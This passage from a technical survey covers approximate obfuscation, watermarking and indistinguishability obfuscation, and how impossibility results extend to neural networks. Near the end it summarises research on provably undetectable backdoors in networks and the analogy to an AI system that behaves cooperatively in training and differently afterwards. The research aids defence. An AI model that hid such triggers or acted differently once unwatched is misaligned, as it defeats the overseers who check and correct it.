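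In 2016, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues therefore allowed the marked program to differ from the original on a few inputs. Under this relaxed definition, they built a watermarking scheme for pseudorandom functions that, as Yang and colleagues note, was the first with a proof of security against every strategy for removing the mark. According to Nishimaki, one of Cohen's co-authors, they also observed that learnable functions can't be watermarked even under this definition.

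If a function can be learned from queries, the attacker can query the marked program, learn the function and write a new program that computes it. The new program uses none of the old code, so it doesn't carry the mark.

A buyer can also write a clean program for a robust unobfuscatable function, even though nobody can learn such a function from queries. Theorem 4.3 already defeats a mark that changes the output on one random input. With a robust function F<sub>k</sub>, the vendor can change the output on any 1% of inputs, and the buyer can still recover k and write a clean program that agrees with the marked one on the other 99%.

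No extraction algorithm can recover the mark from the clean program, because the buyer would have written the same program whatever the mark was. If the mark is a random 20-bit string, the algorithm can only guess, and it has about a one in a million chance of being right. The vendor could stop the attack only by making the program wrong on about half of its inputs. With functions that are merely unobfuscatable, the vendor might need far fewer changes, placed where they disrupt the recovery of k.

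A function that leaks only part of its key can instead make watermarking easier. Yang and colleagues used one to build a scheme in which anyone can mark a program and check for the mark without a secret master key. Each output of the program has two parts. The first comes from a pseudorandom function, which the vendor marks by replacing its key with one that works everywhere except at a single point x\*. The second comes from a robust unobfuscatable pseudorandom function whose hidden secret is a hint.

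The hint consists of x\* and f(y\*), where y\* is the correct output at x\* and f is a one-way function that never maps two different inputs to the same value. To check a program, anyone can recover the hint from the second part, run the first part on x\*, and apply f to the result. If this doesn't give f(y\*), the program is marked.

An attacker can recover the hint too, but can remove the mark only by making the program output y\* at x\*. The hint contains only f(y\*), and the marked key doesn't reveal y\* either. Damaging the program further at x\* doesn't help, because any wrong output there counts as a mark. In one version of the scheme, the hint can be recovered even if the attacker changes the program on almost a sixth of its inputs, because the second function is robust.

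## 2007 to 2021: approximate correctness under weaker security goals

The impossibility results for approximate obfuscators all concern VBB security. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal, compares obfuscated programs only with each other, not with oracle access. Unobfuscatable functions don't rule out iO, so allowing errors might make it easier to achieve. Errors make little difference against efficient attackers, but they sometimes matter a great deal against attackers with unlimited computing power.

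### What iO guarantees

Take two circuits C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> that have the same size and compute the same function. One might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. An obfuscator O achieves iO if no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two it started from. More precisely, for every efficient algorithm A there is a negligible function α such that, for all such pairs,

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\right|\le\alpha(|C_1|).$$

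Any VBB obfuscator meets this condition. A simulator gets the same answers from C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, so it outputs 1 equally often for both. Any adversary it matches must do the same.

iO doesn't promise to hide any particular fact about a program. But Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, showed that an efficient iO obfuscator leaks as little as possible. Anything that one can efficiently learn from the obfuscation of C<sub>1</sub>, one can also efficiently learn from C<sub>2</sub>, or from any other equivalent program of the same size. To do so, obfuscate C<sub>2</sub> and study the result, which looks just like an obfuscation of C<sub>1</sub>.

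This is why unobfuscatable functions don't rule out iO. Every program that computes such a function leaks its secret, so the obfuscations of C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> leak the same secret. That violates VBB security, but it doesn't help anyone tell the two obfuscations apart.

An iO obfuscator exists if it is allowed to run in exponential time. It can search through all circuits, from the smallest up, and output the first one that computes the same function as the original program. The output depends only on the function, so equivalent programs have identical obfuscations. If P = NP, which most researchers doubt, this search would take only polynomial time. A proof that efficient iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

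Attacks broke many early proposals for efficient iO. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons.

### Taking a vote among obfuscated copies

If an iO obfuscator errs on each input with probability 10%, a majority vote over many obfuscations, say 350, reduces the error. Publishing all the copies is safe under iO, though VBB security doesn't guarantee this. If someone could distinguish 350 obfuscations of C<sub>1</sub> from 350 of C<sub>2</sub>, we could replace the copies one at a time and find a single replacement they could detect. Since anyone can run the obfuscator to produce the other 349 copies, this would break iO for a single copy.

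A vote among 350 copies is wrong on any given input with probability at most 0.6<sup>350</sup>, or about 2<sup>−258</sup>. There are 2<sup>128</sup> inputs of 128 bits, so the probability that the vote is wrong on at least one of them is below 2<sup>−129</sup>. The result is an *imperfect* obfuscator, whose output is correct on every input except in a negligible share of runs. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues use this term in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* and prove that imperfect iO is equivalent to an approximate version.

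Voting doesn't correct average error. An obfuscator with an average error of 1% could make every copy wrong on the same 1% of inputs, so a vote on any of those inputs would also be wrong.

### Hiding the input from the faulty program

Nir Bitansky and Vinod Vaikuntanathan solved this problem in 2015 by showing how to turn iO that is right on slightly more than half of its inputs into iO that is right on all of them, except with negligible probability over the obfuscator's coin tosses. The problem had become important because the conversion by Canetti and colleagues removes a random oracle but introduces a small average error. Their solution requires the original obfuscator to be *subexponentially secure*, a stronger condition than ordinary iO security.

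Amplification methods for iO rely on random self-reducibility, as Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation*, point out. As in the attack on robust functions, the queries have to look random. Homomorphic encryption can disguise them:

1. Instead of C, obfuscate a program E that takes an encrypted input, runs C on it under encryption and returns the encrypted answer.
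2. To compute C(x), encrypt x, run the obfuscated E on the ciphertext and decrypt the answer.
3. Repeat this with fresh obfuscations of E and fresh encryptions of x, and take the most common answer.

If the obfuscated E is right on 51% of encryptions of random inputs, it must be right on about 51% of the encryptions of any particular x. Otherwise, someone without the decryption key could learn about the content of a ciphertext by checking whether the obfuscated E and the original E give the same output on it.

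Each vote is therefore right with probability about 51%, whatever x is. With around 890,000 votes, the probability that the program is wrong on even one 128-bit input is below 2<sup>−128</sup>. The obfuscator can make the program deterministic by choosing the randomness for all the encryptions in advance and including it in the program. It has to choose this randomness after producing the faulty programs, so that their errors can't depend on it.

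Secrecy is hard to preserve because the iO guarantee covers only programs with identical outputs. Even if C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> compute the same function, their encrypted versions E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> usually return different ciphertexts of the same answer, just as adding two NOT gates changed the ciphertexts in the attack on approximate VBB obfuscators. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>.

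One solution is to use an encryption scheme whose returned ciphertexts reveal nothing about the circuit except its answer, and to have E generate their randomness with a pseudorandom function. A security proof can then change E<sub>1</sub> into E<sub>2</sub> one input ciphertext at a time. With 1,000-bit ciphertexts, that takes 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. If an attacker's chance of noticing each step is at most 2<sup>−1100</sup>, the total chance is at most 2<sup>−100</sup>. Ordinary security guarantees only that each chance is negligible, which is too weak for this many steps. With subexponential security, the designer can make each chance small enough by choosing longer keys.

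For efficient attackers, approximate iO is about as hard to achieve as exact iO. Anyone who could build a subexponentially secure obfuscator with an average error of 49% could, with some standard cryptography, build one with almost no errors. For VBB security, by contrast, approximate and exact obfuscation are both impossible.

### Correcting errors in compressing obfuscators

The method above makes inputs much longer, because a ciphertext is longer than the string it encrypts. It therefore can't be used with *compressing obfuscators*, which can handle only very short inputs. A compressing obfuscator may run for as long as it takes to write out the program's complete table of outputs, but the obfuscated program must be somewhat shorter than the table. For programs with n input bits, Asharov and colleagues require the obfuscated program's size to be at most 2<sup>n(1−ε)</sup> times a polynomial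 in the size of the circuit, for some constant ε > 0.

With 20 input bits, the table has about a million rows, and for ε = 0.1 the first factor is 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000. If encryption turned the 20 bits into a 1,000-bit ciphertext, the table would have 2<sup>1000</sup> rows.

Even an obfuscator with this modest compression yields full iO if it works for all circuits and is combined with *learning with errors* (LWE), a standard assumption that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. Both the obfuscator and LWE must be subexponentially secure.

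In 2018, Asharov and colleagues showed how to make a compressing obfuscator perfectly correct, even if it is initially correct with probability only slightly above one half over random inputs and its own coin tosses. They combine cryptographic tools with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message to recover it when some of its symbols are wrong. Such codes suit programs with few possible inputs, because a user can run the program on every input and decode all the symbols together, so it matters less which ones are wrong.

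The conversion assumes LWE and non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, which consist of a single message from prover to verifier. Polynomial security is enough for all the ingredients. Going through every input one at a time also takes far fewer steps here, a million instead of 2<sup>1000</sup>.

### Attackers with unlimited computing power

*Statistical* iO is a stronger version of iO in which even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell apart the obfuscations of two equivalent programs. The *statistical distance* between two distributions is the largest difference that any test can detect between them, however long the test takes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Statistical iO requires the distance between O(C<sub>1</sub>) and O(C<sub>2</sub>) to be negligible.

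Approximate indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be useful despite its errors, because it is enough to build public-key encryption from one-way functions. *On Statistically Secure Obfuscation with Approximate Correctness* (Brakerski, Brzuska and Fleischhacker, 2016) describes that goal as one of the main open problems in theoretical cryptography.

Goldwasser and Rothblum had already shown that exact statistical iO is very unlikely to exist. Their argument uses formulas, which are simple programs that output 1 if an assignment of true and false to their variables satisfies certain conditions. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is a hard problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that anyone can check. In this case, the satisfying assignment is the proof. There is no obvious short proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

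An exact statistical obfuscator would provide short proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. Let φ be the formula, and let ψ be a formula of the same size that is known to be unsatisfiable. If φ is also unsatisfiable, both formulas always output 0, so their obfuscations have almost the same distribution. Some coin tosses r for φ and r′ for ψ therefore produce exactly the same obfuscated circuit. The pair (r, r′) is the proof, and anyone can check it by running the obfuscator twice. If φ is satisfiable, no such pair exists, because one circuit can't correctly compute two different functions.

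The pair (r, r′) is therefore a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable. Volkovich (2021) uses this argument in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* to show that exact statistical iO would imply NP ⊆ coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely. The argument needs only one shared circuit, so it works whenever the statistical distance is below 1, even at 0.999.

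Volkovich also shows that the result holds even if the obfuscator resists only efficient attackers who can query an oracle for the *minimum circuit size problem*, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of a given size can compute a given table of outputs. Such an attacker can often find coin tosses that lead from C<sub>1</sub> to a given obfuscated circuit. If the obfuscations of C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> had no circuit in common, finding these coin tosses would show that the circuit came from C<sub>1</sub>. A secure obfuscator must therefore be able to produce at least one circuit from both C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, so the short proof still exists.

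### Errors and interactive proofs

If an obfuscator is imperfect, a circuit that it could output for both programs doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent, because that circuit might be one of the rare faulty outputs. The prover must instead show that the obfuscator's output distributions for the two programs are close overall, which requires a more flexible kind of proof.

In an *AM* proof, the verifier sends random bits, a prover with unlimited computing power replies once, and the verifier checks the reply efficiently. The verifier may reach the wrong conclusion with a small probability. AM is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs, and coAM is the class whose "no" answers do. Every NP problem is in AM, since the prover can send the short proof. The assumption that NP is not contained in AM ∩ coAM therefore means that some "no" answers to NP problems, such as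 "this formula is unsatisfiable", have no AM proof. If they all did, the *polynomial hierarchy*, an infinite series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level.

A verifier can use AM proofs to check whether two efficiently samplable distributions are close or far apart. Suppose a formula φ has a satisfying assignment x, ψ is an unsatisfiable formula, and the obfuscator's error on each input is at most ε. The obfuscation of φ outputs 1 on x with probability at least 1 − ε, and the obfuscation of ψ outputs 1 on x with probability at most ε. The statistical distance between the two obfuscations is therefore at least 1 − 2ε. If φ is unsatisfiable, the distance is close to 0, so the two cases remain easy to separate at an error of, for example, 5%. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that their negative results hold for a small constant error on each input.

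This argument fails when the obfuscated program may be wrong on some inputs, for the same reason that a program that always rejects can count as an approximate signature verifier. If φ has only one satisfying assignment among 2<sup>128</sup>, the obfuscator can output a program that always returns 0, as it would for ψ. Earlier approaches relied on programs that return the same output on almost every input, and such programs always have approximate statistical obfuscations.

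### A pseudorandom function as the baseline

Brakerski and colleagues therefore hide the formula in a program whose normal outputs look random. Let G<sub>k</sub> be a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs. For a formula Ψ and a random string s, they define

$$P(x)=\begin{cases}G_k(x)\oplus 1 & \text{if } x\oplus s \text{ satisfies }\Psi\\ G_k(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof uses only formulas with at most one satisfying assignment, for which deciding satisfiability is still hard enough. If the formula Ψ is unsatisfiable, P computes G<sub>k</sub>. Otherwise, P computes G<sub>k</sub> with exactly one output flipped, at an input x<sub>0</sub> that is uniformly random because s is.

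For example, suppose G<sub>k</sub> outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If s is 11 and only 01 satisfies Ψ, then x<sub>0</sub> is 10, because 10 ⊕ 11 = 01. P outputs 1, 0, 1 and 1.

An obfuscator with a small average error could afford to undo this one flip. The proof shows that an efficient obfuscator can't find out that there is anything to undo:

1. Let Q be a program with a *punctured* key, which computes G<sub>k</sub> everywhere except at x<sub>0</sub>, and a separate bit b that Q returns at x<sub>0</sub>. Someone who sees the punctured key can't tell G<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) from a random bit.
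2. If b is the correct value, Q computes G<sub>k</sub>. Its obfuscation must then look like an obfuscation of the ordinary program for G<sub>k</sub>, which is right at a random input with probability at least 1 − ε. So the obfuscated Q returns b at x<sub>0</sub> with a probability of about 1 − ε or more.
3. If b is the flipped value, the obfuscated Q must return b about as often. Otherwise, running the obfuscator on Q would reveal whether b was correct, which would break the pseudorandom function.
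4. If Ψ has a satisfying assignment, P computes the same function as Q with the flipped bit. By iO, the obfuscated P also returns the flipped bit at x<sub>0</sub> with a probability of about 1 − ε or more.

The obfuscation of the ordinary program returns the flipped bit at x<sub>0</sub> with probability at most ε. The distance between the two obfuscations is therefore at least about 1 − 2ε if Ψ is satisfiable, and negligible if it isn't. Even with an average error of 40%, the distance is at least about 0.2 when Ψ is satisfiable. An AM proof that the distance is small would again prove that Ψ is unsatisfiable.

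Brakerski and colleagues conclude that if one-way functions exist and NP is not contained in AM ∩ coAM, then approximate statistical iO doesn't exist, even with errors just below one half. The proof needs one-way functions to build G<sub>k</sub>, so it doesn't apply if they don't exist.

Volkovich doesn't assume one-way functions, but he considers imperfect obfuscators, which must produce a fully correct program in most runs. Neither his result nor that of Brakerski and colleagues implies the other, because his uses a weaker assumption but rules out a more demanding kind of obfuscator. The table lists what would follow if statistical iO existed for all circuits.

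| Errors allowed | Consequence | Does the proof assume one-way functions? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | NP ⊆ coNP | No | Volkovich |
| Any error in the program, in a small share of runs | NP ⊆ coAM | No | Volkovich |
| A small constant error on each input | The polynomial hierarchy collapses | No | Goldwasser and Rothblum |
| An average error noticeably below one half | NP ⊆ AM ∩ coAM | Yes | Brakerski and colleagues |

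### Obfuscations that are only partly alike

Statistical iO requires a negligible distance between the obfuscations of equivalent programs. Brakerski and colleagues also consider *correlation obfuscators*, which allow a larger distance δ. Under the same assumptions, their proof rules these out if δ is noticeably below (1 − 2ε)/3.

The factor of three comes from using the security guarantee three times. Steps 2 and 4 each lower the probability that the obfuscated program returns the flipped bit by up to δ, so the distance for a satisfiable formula is about 1 − 2ε − 2δ. For an unsatisfiable formula, the distance can be as large as δ. The argument can therefore distinguish the two cases only if 3δ is less than 1 − 2ε.

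For larger δ, a trivial obfuscator sometimes works. Given a yes-or-no program, with probability 2ε it outputs a program that always returns 0 or always returns 1, chosen by a coin toss. Otherwise, it outputs the original program unchanged. Its error is ε, because the constant matches the original program's answer half the time. For two equivalent programs, the distance between the obfuscator's output distributions is at most 1 − 2ε, because the outputs have the same distribution whenever it discards the original program.

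| Average error ε | Proof rules out δ below about | Trivial obfuscator achieves δ of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

With exact correctness, an obfuscator achieving any distance δ below 1 would imply NP ⊆ coNP, but allowing an average error of 10% makes a distance of 0.8 easy to achieve. The trivial obfuscator that does this usually publishes the source code, so it gives no useful protection. Between the two bounds, Brakerski and colleagues found a small range of parameters where an obfuscator would still give public-key encryption from one-way functions. They left open whether such obfuscators exist.

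### Obfuscating functions that one can learn

Allowing errors also helps with functions that are simple enough to learn approximately from examples. An obfuscator can run the original program on random inputs, give the results to a learning algorithm and publish the program the algorithm produces. The published program depends only on the function and the random choices, so equivalent programs lead to exactly the same distribution of published programs. The learned program may be wrong on some inputs, which is acceptable if the obfuscator only has to be approximately correct.

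Asharov and colleagues use learning algorithms to obfuscate AC<sup>0</sup>, the class of circuits with a fixed number of layers whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. For any constant ε > 0, they obtain an approximately correct obfuscator with statistical security that runs in time 2<sup>n<sup>ε</sup></sup> times a polynomial in the circuit's size. This running time is more than polynomial, but far less than the 2<sup>n</sup> steps needed to list every output.

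With exact correctness, they achieve much less compression for AC<sup>0</sup>, and the obfuscator may take as long as writing out the table. They also show that an exact obfuscator running in time 2<sup>n(1−ε)</sup> would give unexpectedly fast AM proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. For large enough ε, such proofs may well not exist.

The approximate construction doesn't extend to circuits that can compute puncturable pseudorandom functions of the kind Brakerski and colleagues use. For those circuits, even approximate statistical obfuscation in time 2<sup>n<sup>ε</sup></sup> would give AM proofs of unsatisfiability that take about that long. Without one-way functions, there would be no pseudorandom functions, so this barrier wouldn't apply. Brakerski and colleagues observe that approximate statistical iO would then exist in an average-case form, for programs drawn at random.

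## 2023 to 2026: whether approximation offers neural networks an escape

The impossibility theorems cover neural networks, which are programs too, and tolerating errors avoids the theorems only in special cases. An approximate obfuscator might seem good enough for networks because small errors are normal in them. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same calculation can therefore give slightly different results if its steps come in a different order. Such differences don't matter when, for example, a classifier gives a photo of a cat a score of 0.93 instead of 0.94.

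### Circuits as networks and networks as circuits

The theorems concern Boolean circuits. The argument below extends them to neural networks using basic facts about circuits and networks, and it does not come from a particular paper.

A neural network that runs on a computer is already a Boolean circuit. Each number is a string of bits, often 16 or 32, and adding, multiplying and rounding such strings takes a modest number of gates. The resulting circuit gives exactly the same outputs as the network, including the effects of rounding.

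The reverse conversion is also easy. A common type of network unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). For bits x and y, such units can replace gates:

| Gate | Network version |
|---|---|
| NOT x | max(0, 1 − x) |
| x AND y | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| x OR y | 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) |

A circuit of a million gates becomes a network of about a million units, each with two weights and a constant. The network therefore has about three million parameters, whereas language models often have billions. If each layer can take input only from the one before it, the network also needs extra units to carry values forward.

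There is one complication. Networks accept any numbers as inputs, not just 0 and 1, and unusual inputs can reveal secrets. Take a password checker for a 128-bit string a that contains w ones. A single unit can do the job by computing

$$\max(0,\; S_1-S_0-w+1),$$

where S<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the inputs at the positions where a has a 1, and S<sub>0</sub> is the sum of the others. On bits, this gives 1 for the correct password and 0 for everything else. But suppose someone enters 1,000 at one position and 0 everywhere else. The output is positive if a has a 1 at that position and zero if it doesn't, so 128 queries reveal the password.

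The network can prevent this by first rounding every input to a bit. If the inputs are multiples of 1/256, and small enough for the arithmetic to be exact, two units per input are enough:

$$\max(0,\,256x-127)-\max(0,\,256x-128).$$

This is 0 when x is below one half and 1 otherwise. Querying the network then reveals nothing more than querying the circuit would.

An obfuscator for neural networks could be used to build one for circuits. It would convert the circuit to a network, obfuscate the network, and convert the result back to a circuit. The final circuit would make the same errors on bit strings as the obfuscated network. An attacker who could learn something from the final circuit could also learn it from the obfuscated network, because anyone can convert that network to the circuit.

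If one-way functions exist, no obfuscator achieves VBB security for all neural networks, even if it is allowed to err with negligible probability on each input. If trapdoor permutations exist, no obfuscator achieves VBB security for all neural networks while keeping its average error on random bit strings noticeably below one half.

### Few layers are enough

The conversion turns a deep circuit into a deep network, so it leaves open whether networks with only a few layers are easier to protect. Barak and colleagues show that they are not for exact obfuscators, assuming that factoring *Blum integers* is hard. These are products of two primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 77 = 7 × 11.

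Their result concerns circuits made of *threshold gates*. A threshold gate adds up its inputs, possibly with weights, and outputs 1 if the sum s reaches some threshold t. This is a simple artificial neuron. With whole-number weights, two units of the kind described above can replace it, because

$$\max(0,\,s-t+1)-\max(0,\,s-t)$$

is 1 if s is at least t and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers therefore becomes a network with a fixed number of layers.

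The unobfuscatable circuit H has three components. Two of them, C and T, mainly compare their input with the secret a, which takes very few layers. The third, D, mostly encrypts, decrypts and evaluates pseudorandom functions. Assuming that factoring Blum integers is hard, Naor and Reingold had constructed pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. Barak and colleagues use these functions for the encryption scheme and for generating D's randomness, so all of H fits into a constant number of layers, and only their width grows with the length of the secrets. The same conclusion follows from the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is also standard.

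The attack processes one gate at a time, so it works however many layers the obfuscated network has.

Robust unobfuscatable functions, whose secrets leak even from programs that give many wrong answers, may also fit into constant depth. A promising candidate is the version that tolerates an average error below 1/8 and whose attacker takes votes. To answer a query, this function only has to decrypt a ciphertext, evaluate a pseudorandom function, XOR some strings or encrypt one. The attacker does all the homomorphic computation. In a lattice-based scheme, decryption mostly consists of adding numbers modulo q and checking which half of the range the total falls in. These operations suit threshold gates, and encryption is similar.

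This argument is plausible but unproven, and it relies on lattice assumptions as well as factoring. It also leaves the question open for the functions of Bitansky and Paneth, which tolerate an error of almost one half. Those functions include a verification key in their outputs, and they may need more layers to produce whatever the attacker checks with it. So for networks of constant depth, only the result about exact obfuscation is firm.

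### When only some inputs reach the secret

The 2013 theorem measures errors on uniformly random inputs to the robust function. That function might be only a small part of a network, in which case the error needed to protect the key depends on how often inputs reach that part. The condition below is derived from the theorem.

Suppose a share p of a network's inputs reaches a part that computes a robust function F<sub>k</sub>, and that these inputs are uniformly random within that part. The rest of the network has nothing to do with k. If the obfuscated network is wrong on a share q of all inputs, it is wrong on at most a share q/p of the inputs to this part, even if every error falls there. The theorem guarantees that the key leaks if this share is noticeably below one half, which means

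$$q<\frac{p}{2}.$$

The table shows what this means if the obfuscated network is wrong on 1% of all inputs.

| Share of inputs that reach F<sub>k</sub> | Largest possible error within that part | Does the theorem guarantee a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 3% | 33% | Yes |
| 2% | 50% | No |
| 1% | 100% | No |

With p = 10%, the obfuscated network still computes F<sub>k</sub> correctly on at least 90% of the relevant inputs, far more than the attacker needs. If the 1% error is an average over the obfuscator's runs, some runs may do worse, but at most two in nine (0.10/0.45) can have an error of 45% or more on these inputs. The key therefore leaks in at least seven runs out of nine.

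With p = 1%, the obfuscator can replace the part that computes F<sub>k</sub> with one that outputs zeros. This removes the key, and the network is still right on 99% of inputs.

This escape is real but unattractive, because a network that examines medical scans could likewise stop recognising a disease that appears in 1% of them and still count as 99% correct. A general-purpose obfuscator also has to handle networks in which p is large, and the theorem still applies to those.

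Photographs and sentences don't look like uniformly random strings, which poses another problem for the attacker. The theorem can still apply if realistic inputs are not too unevenly distributed. Suppose each string in the relevant part is at most c times less likely among realistic inputs than under the uniform distribution. Then the error on uniform strings is at most c times the error on realistic ones, and the condition becomes q < p/(2c). With p = 10% and c = 5, the key leaks if q is below 1%.

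But if most strings never occur among realistic inputs, no such c exists. An obfuscator could then make the network work properly on photographs and return nonsense on the random-looking strings used in the attack. The 2013 theorem does not rule out an obfuscator that guarantees correct answers only on photographs.

Both escapes depend on averaging over inputs. If the obfuscated network must be right with probability 99% on each input, the obfuscator can't delete a rarely used part or let the network return nonsense on unusual strings. The error on uniformly random inputs to F<sub>k</sub> is then at most 1%, whatever p is and whatever realistic inputs look like.

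### Scores instead of bits

A network usually outputs a score, and its user compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. The distance between the score and the threshold is the *margin*. With a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the margin is 0.4, so an error of 0.3 leaves the decision unchanged. With a score of 0.52, the same error could reverse it.

In a network built from a circuit, every correct output is exactly 0 or 1, so the margin is 0.5. If an obfuscator changed these outputs by up to 0.4, an attacker could round them and recover the exact function. The attack from the proof for exact obfuscation would then work unchanged, so adding a small amount of noise to the outputs doesn't prevent it.

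An obfuscator could also make small errors on most inputs and large ones on a few. Engineers often measure such errors by the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the intended and actual outputs. A rounded bit can be wrong only if the output is off by at least 0.5, which adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squares. If the squared error, summed over all of a network's outputs, averages E across inputs, then at most a fraction 4E of inputs can produce any wrong bits.

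If an approximation of a robust function with 128 output bits has a mean squared error of 0.0001 per bit, E is 0.0128. At least 94% of answers are then entirely correct after rounding, so the 2013 theorem applies. If the mean squared error is 0.001 per bit, the upper bound on wrong answers rises to 51%, which is too high to guarantee a leak.

Errors in the scores can therefore help an obfuscator only if they are large enough to change decisions, and such errors count towards q like any others. A trained network may have many scores close to its threshold, so that small errors change more decisions, but this makes the network less accurate as well as harder to attack.

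### Networks that one can learn from queries

Some functions are easy to obfuscate approximately because they have little to hide. As with AC<sup>0</sup> circuits, an obfuscator can publish a learned copy.

This satisfies VBB security perfectly. A simulator runs the same learning algorithm using its own queries, gives the resulting copy to the adversary, and outputs the adversary's answer. The published copy and the simulator's copy have the same distribution because the obfuscator used the original program only to answer queries.

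Decision trees are an example. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a final output. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, note that nobody appears to know an efficient way to learn polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. There is an efficient method if the learner can also choose queries. An obfuscator can query the tree it is given, so it can use this method to publish a copy that is right on, say, 99% of random inputs.

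The copy doesn't reveal how the original tree was arranged, or anything else that queries don't reveal. But it doesn't help a seller who wants to stop customers from reproducing the function, because they could have built the same copy by querying the original.

For trained networks, the corresponding method is to train a second network on the first one's outputs. If the second network performs well, publishing it is a form of approximate obfuscation. If it performs badly, this method failed to learn something in the original, and an obfuscator that relies on learning would lose it too.

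### What obfuscation can hide in a network

Learnability also matters when someone wants to find a *backdoor*, a change that makes a network behave differently on a secret trigger. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker produces a function f\* that gives the wrong answer at x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
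4. A defender receives the full code of either f, together with a random input, or f\*, together with x\*, and has to say which.

In this game, f\* is an approximate copy of f, and the defender has to recognise one of the copy's errors. The game is not about VBB security, though, since the defender doesn't try to extract a secret from the code.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the function from examples under any distribution, the defender can win. They run the function they received on random inputs, use the answers to learn a clean copy, and run both on the suspicious input. If the two outputs differ, the input is probably the trigger. This works because f\* is rarely wrong on random inputs. The defender can keep each set of examples small enough that at least four sets in five contain no wrong answers, then repeat the process and take a majority vote.

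When computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to dε. The *VC dimension*, d, is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, dε is 0.001.

Efficient defenders can't protect all polynomial-size circuits if iO and one-way functions exist. Christiano and colleagues prove this using a pseudorandom function with a punctured key, which works everywhere except at one point, as Brakerski and colleagues did in 2016. The attacker obfuscates a program that contains the punctured key and separately stores the wrong output for the trigger, x\*. If the stored output were correct, the program would compute the same function as the ordinary one, so iO hides the change of key. As in the 2016 proof, the punctured key doesn't reveal whether the stored output is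 correct. An efficient defender can therefore do essentially no better than guess, even when given all the code and the trigger.

This also applies to general networks, because circuits and networks can be converted into each other. An obfuscator can hide that one particular answer is wrong, even though no obfuscator can hide every secret that queries don't reveal.

Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the questions on an input's path through the tree. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path with 20 or more questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, they must lie at the end of a long path in the original or the altered tree. A random trigger is unlikely to lie there in the original, so a long path is a warning sign.

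Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defenders can protect circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. If factoring is hard, exact VBB obfuscation is impossible for this class of circuits, because it is impossible even for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are no more powerful.

They study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves cooperatively during training and differently afterwards. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense. A defender of a real network may also know more about it than the defender in the game does. In the construction above, anyone with the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger, and the data and records from a network's training might help a defender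 in a similar way.

### What the theorems leave open for trained networks

No theorem above shows that a particular image classifier or language model is impossible to obfuscate. VBB security isn't a meaningful condition for a single, fixed network, because the simulator may depend on the class of programs. If the class contains only one network, the simulator can have that network's code built in and needs no queries.

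Whether neural networks can be obfuscated is a meaningful question only for a family of networks, such as all those that a certain training method could produce. If the family includes every setting of the weights in a sufficiently large architecture, it also includes the counterexamples. An obfuscator could avoid them only by exploiting what training does to the weights. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a part that decrypts ciphertexts and processes them for an attacker, but the absence of such a part doesn't provide a way to hide the rest of the network.

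Barak and colleagues suggest that restricting the form or purpose of programs may be more promising than restricting their complexity. A complexity restriction that excluded constant-depth threshold circuits would leave only very weak classes. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that restrictions on purpose have limits too. It considers a version of VBB security in which the program is random and the adversary may have additional information related to it. If iO exists for all circuits, no family with super-polynomial *pseudo-entropy* has an obfuscator that meets this definition. Roughly, the outputs of such a family look to any efficient observer as if they contained more than a polynomial amount of randomness.

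All families of pseudorandom functions and of encryption algorithms have this much pseudo-entropy, including those not designed as counterexamples. A network that performs encryption would have it too. The theorem leaves open whether the networks that people actually train do.

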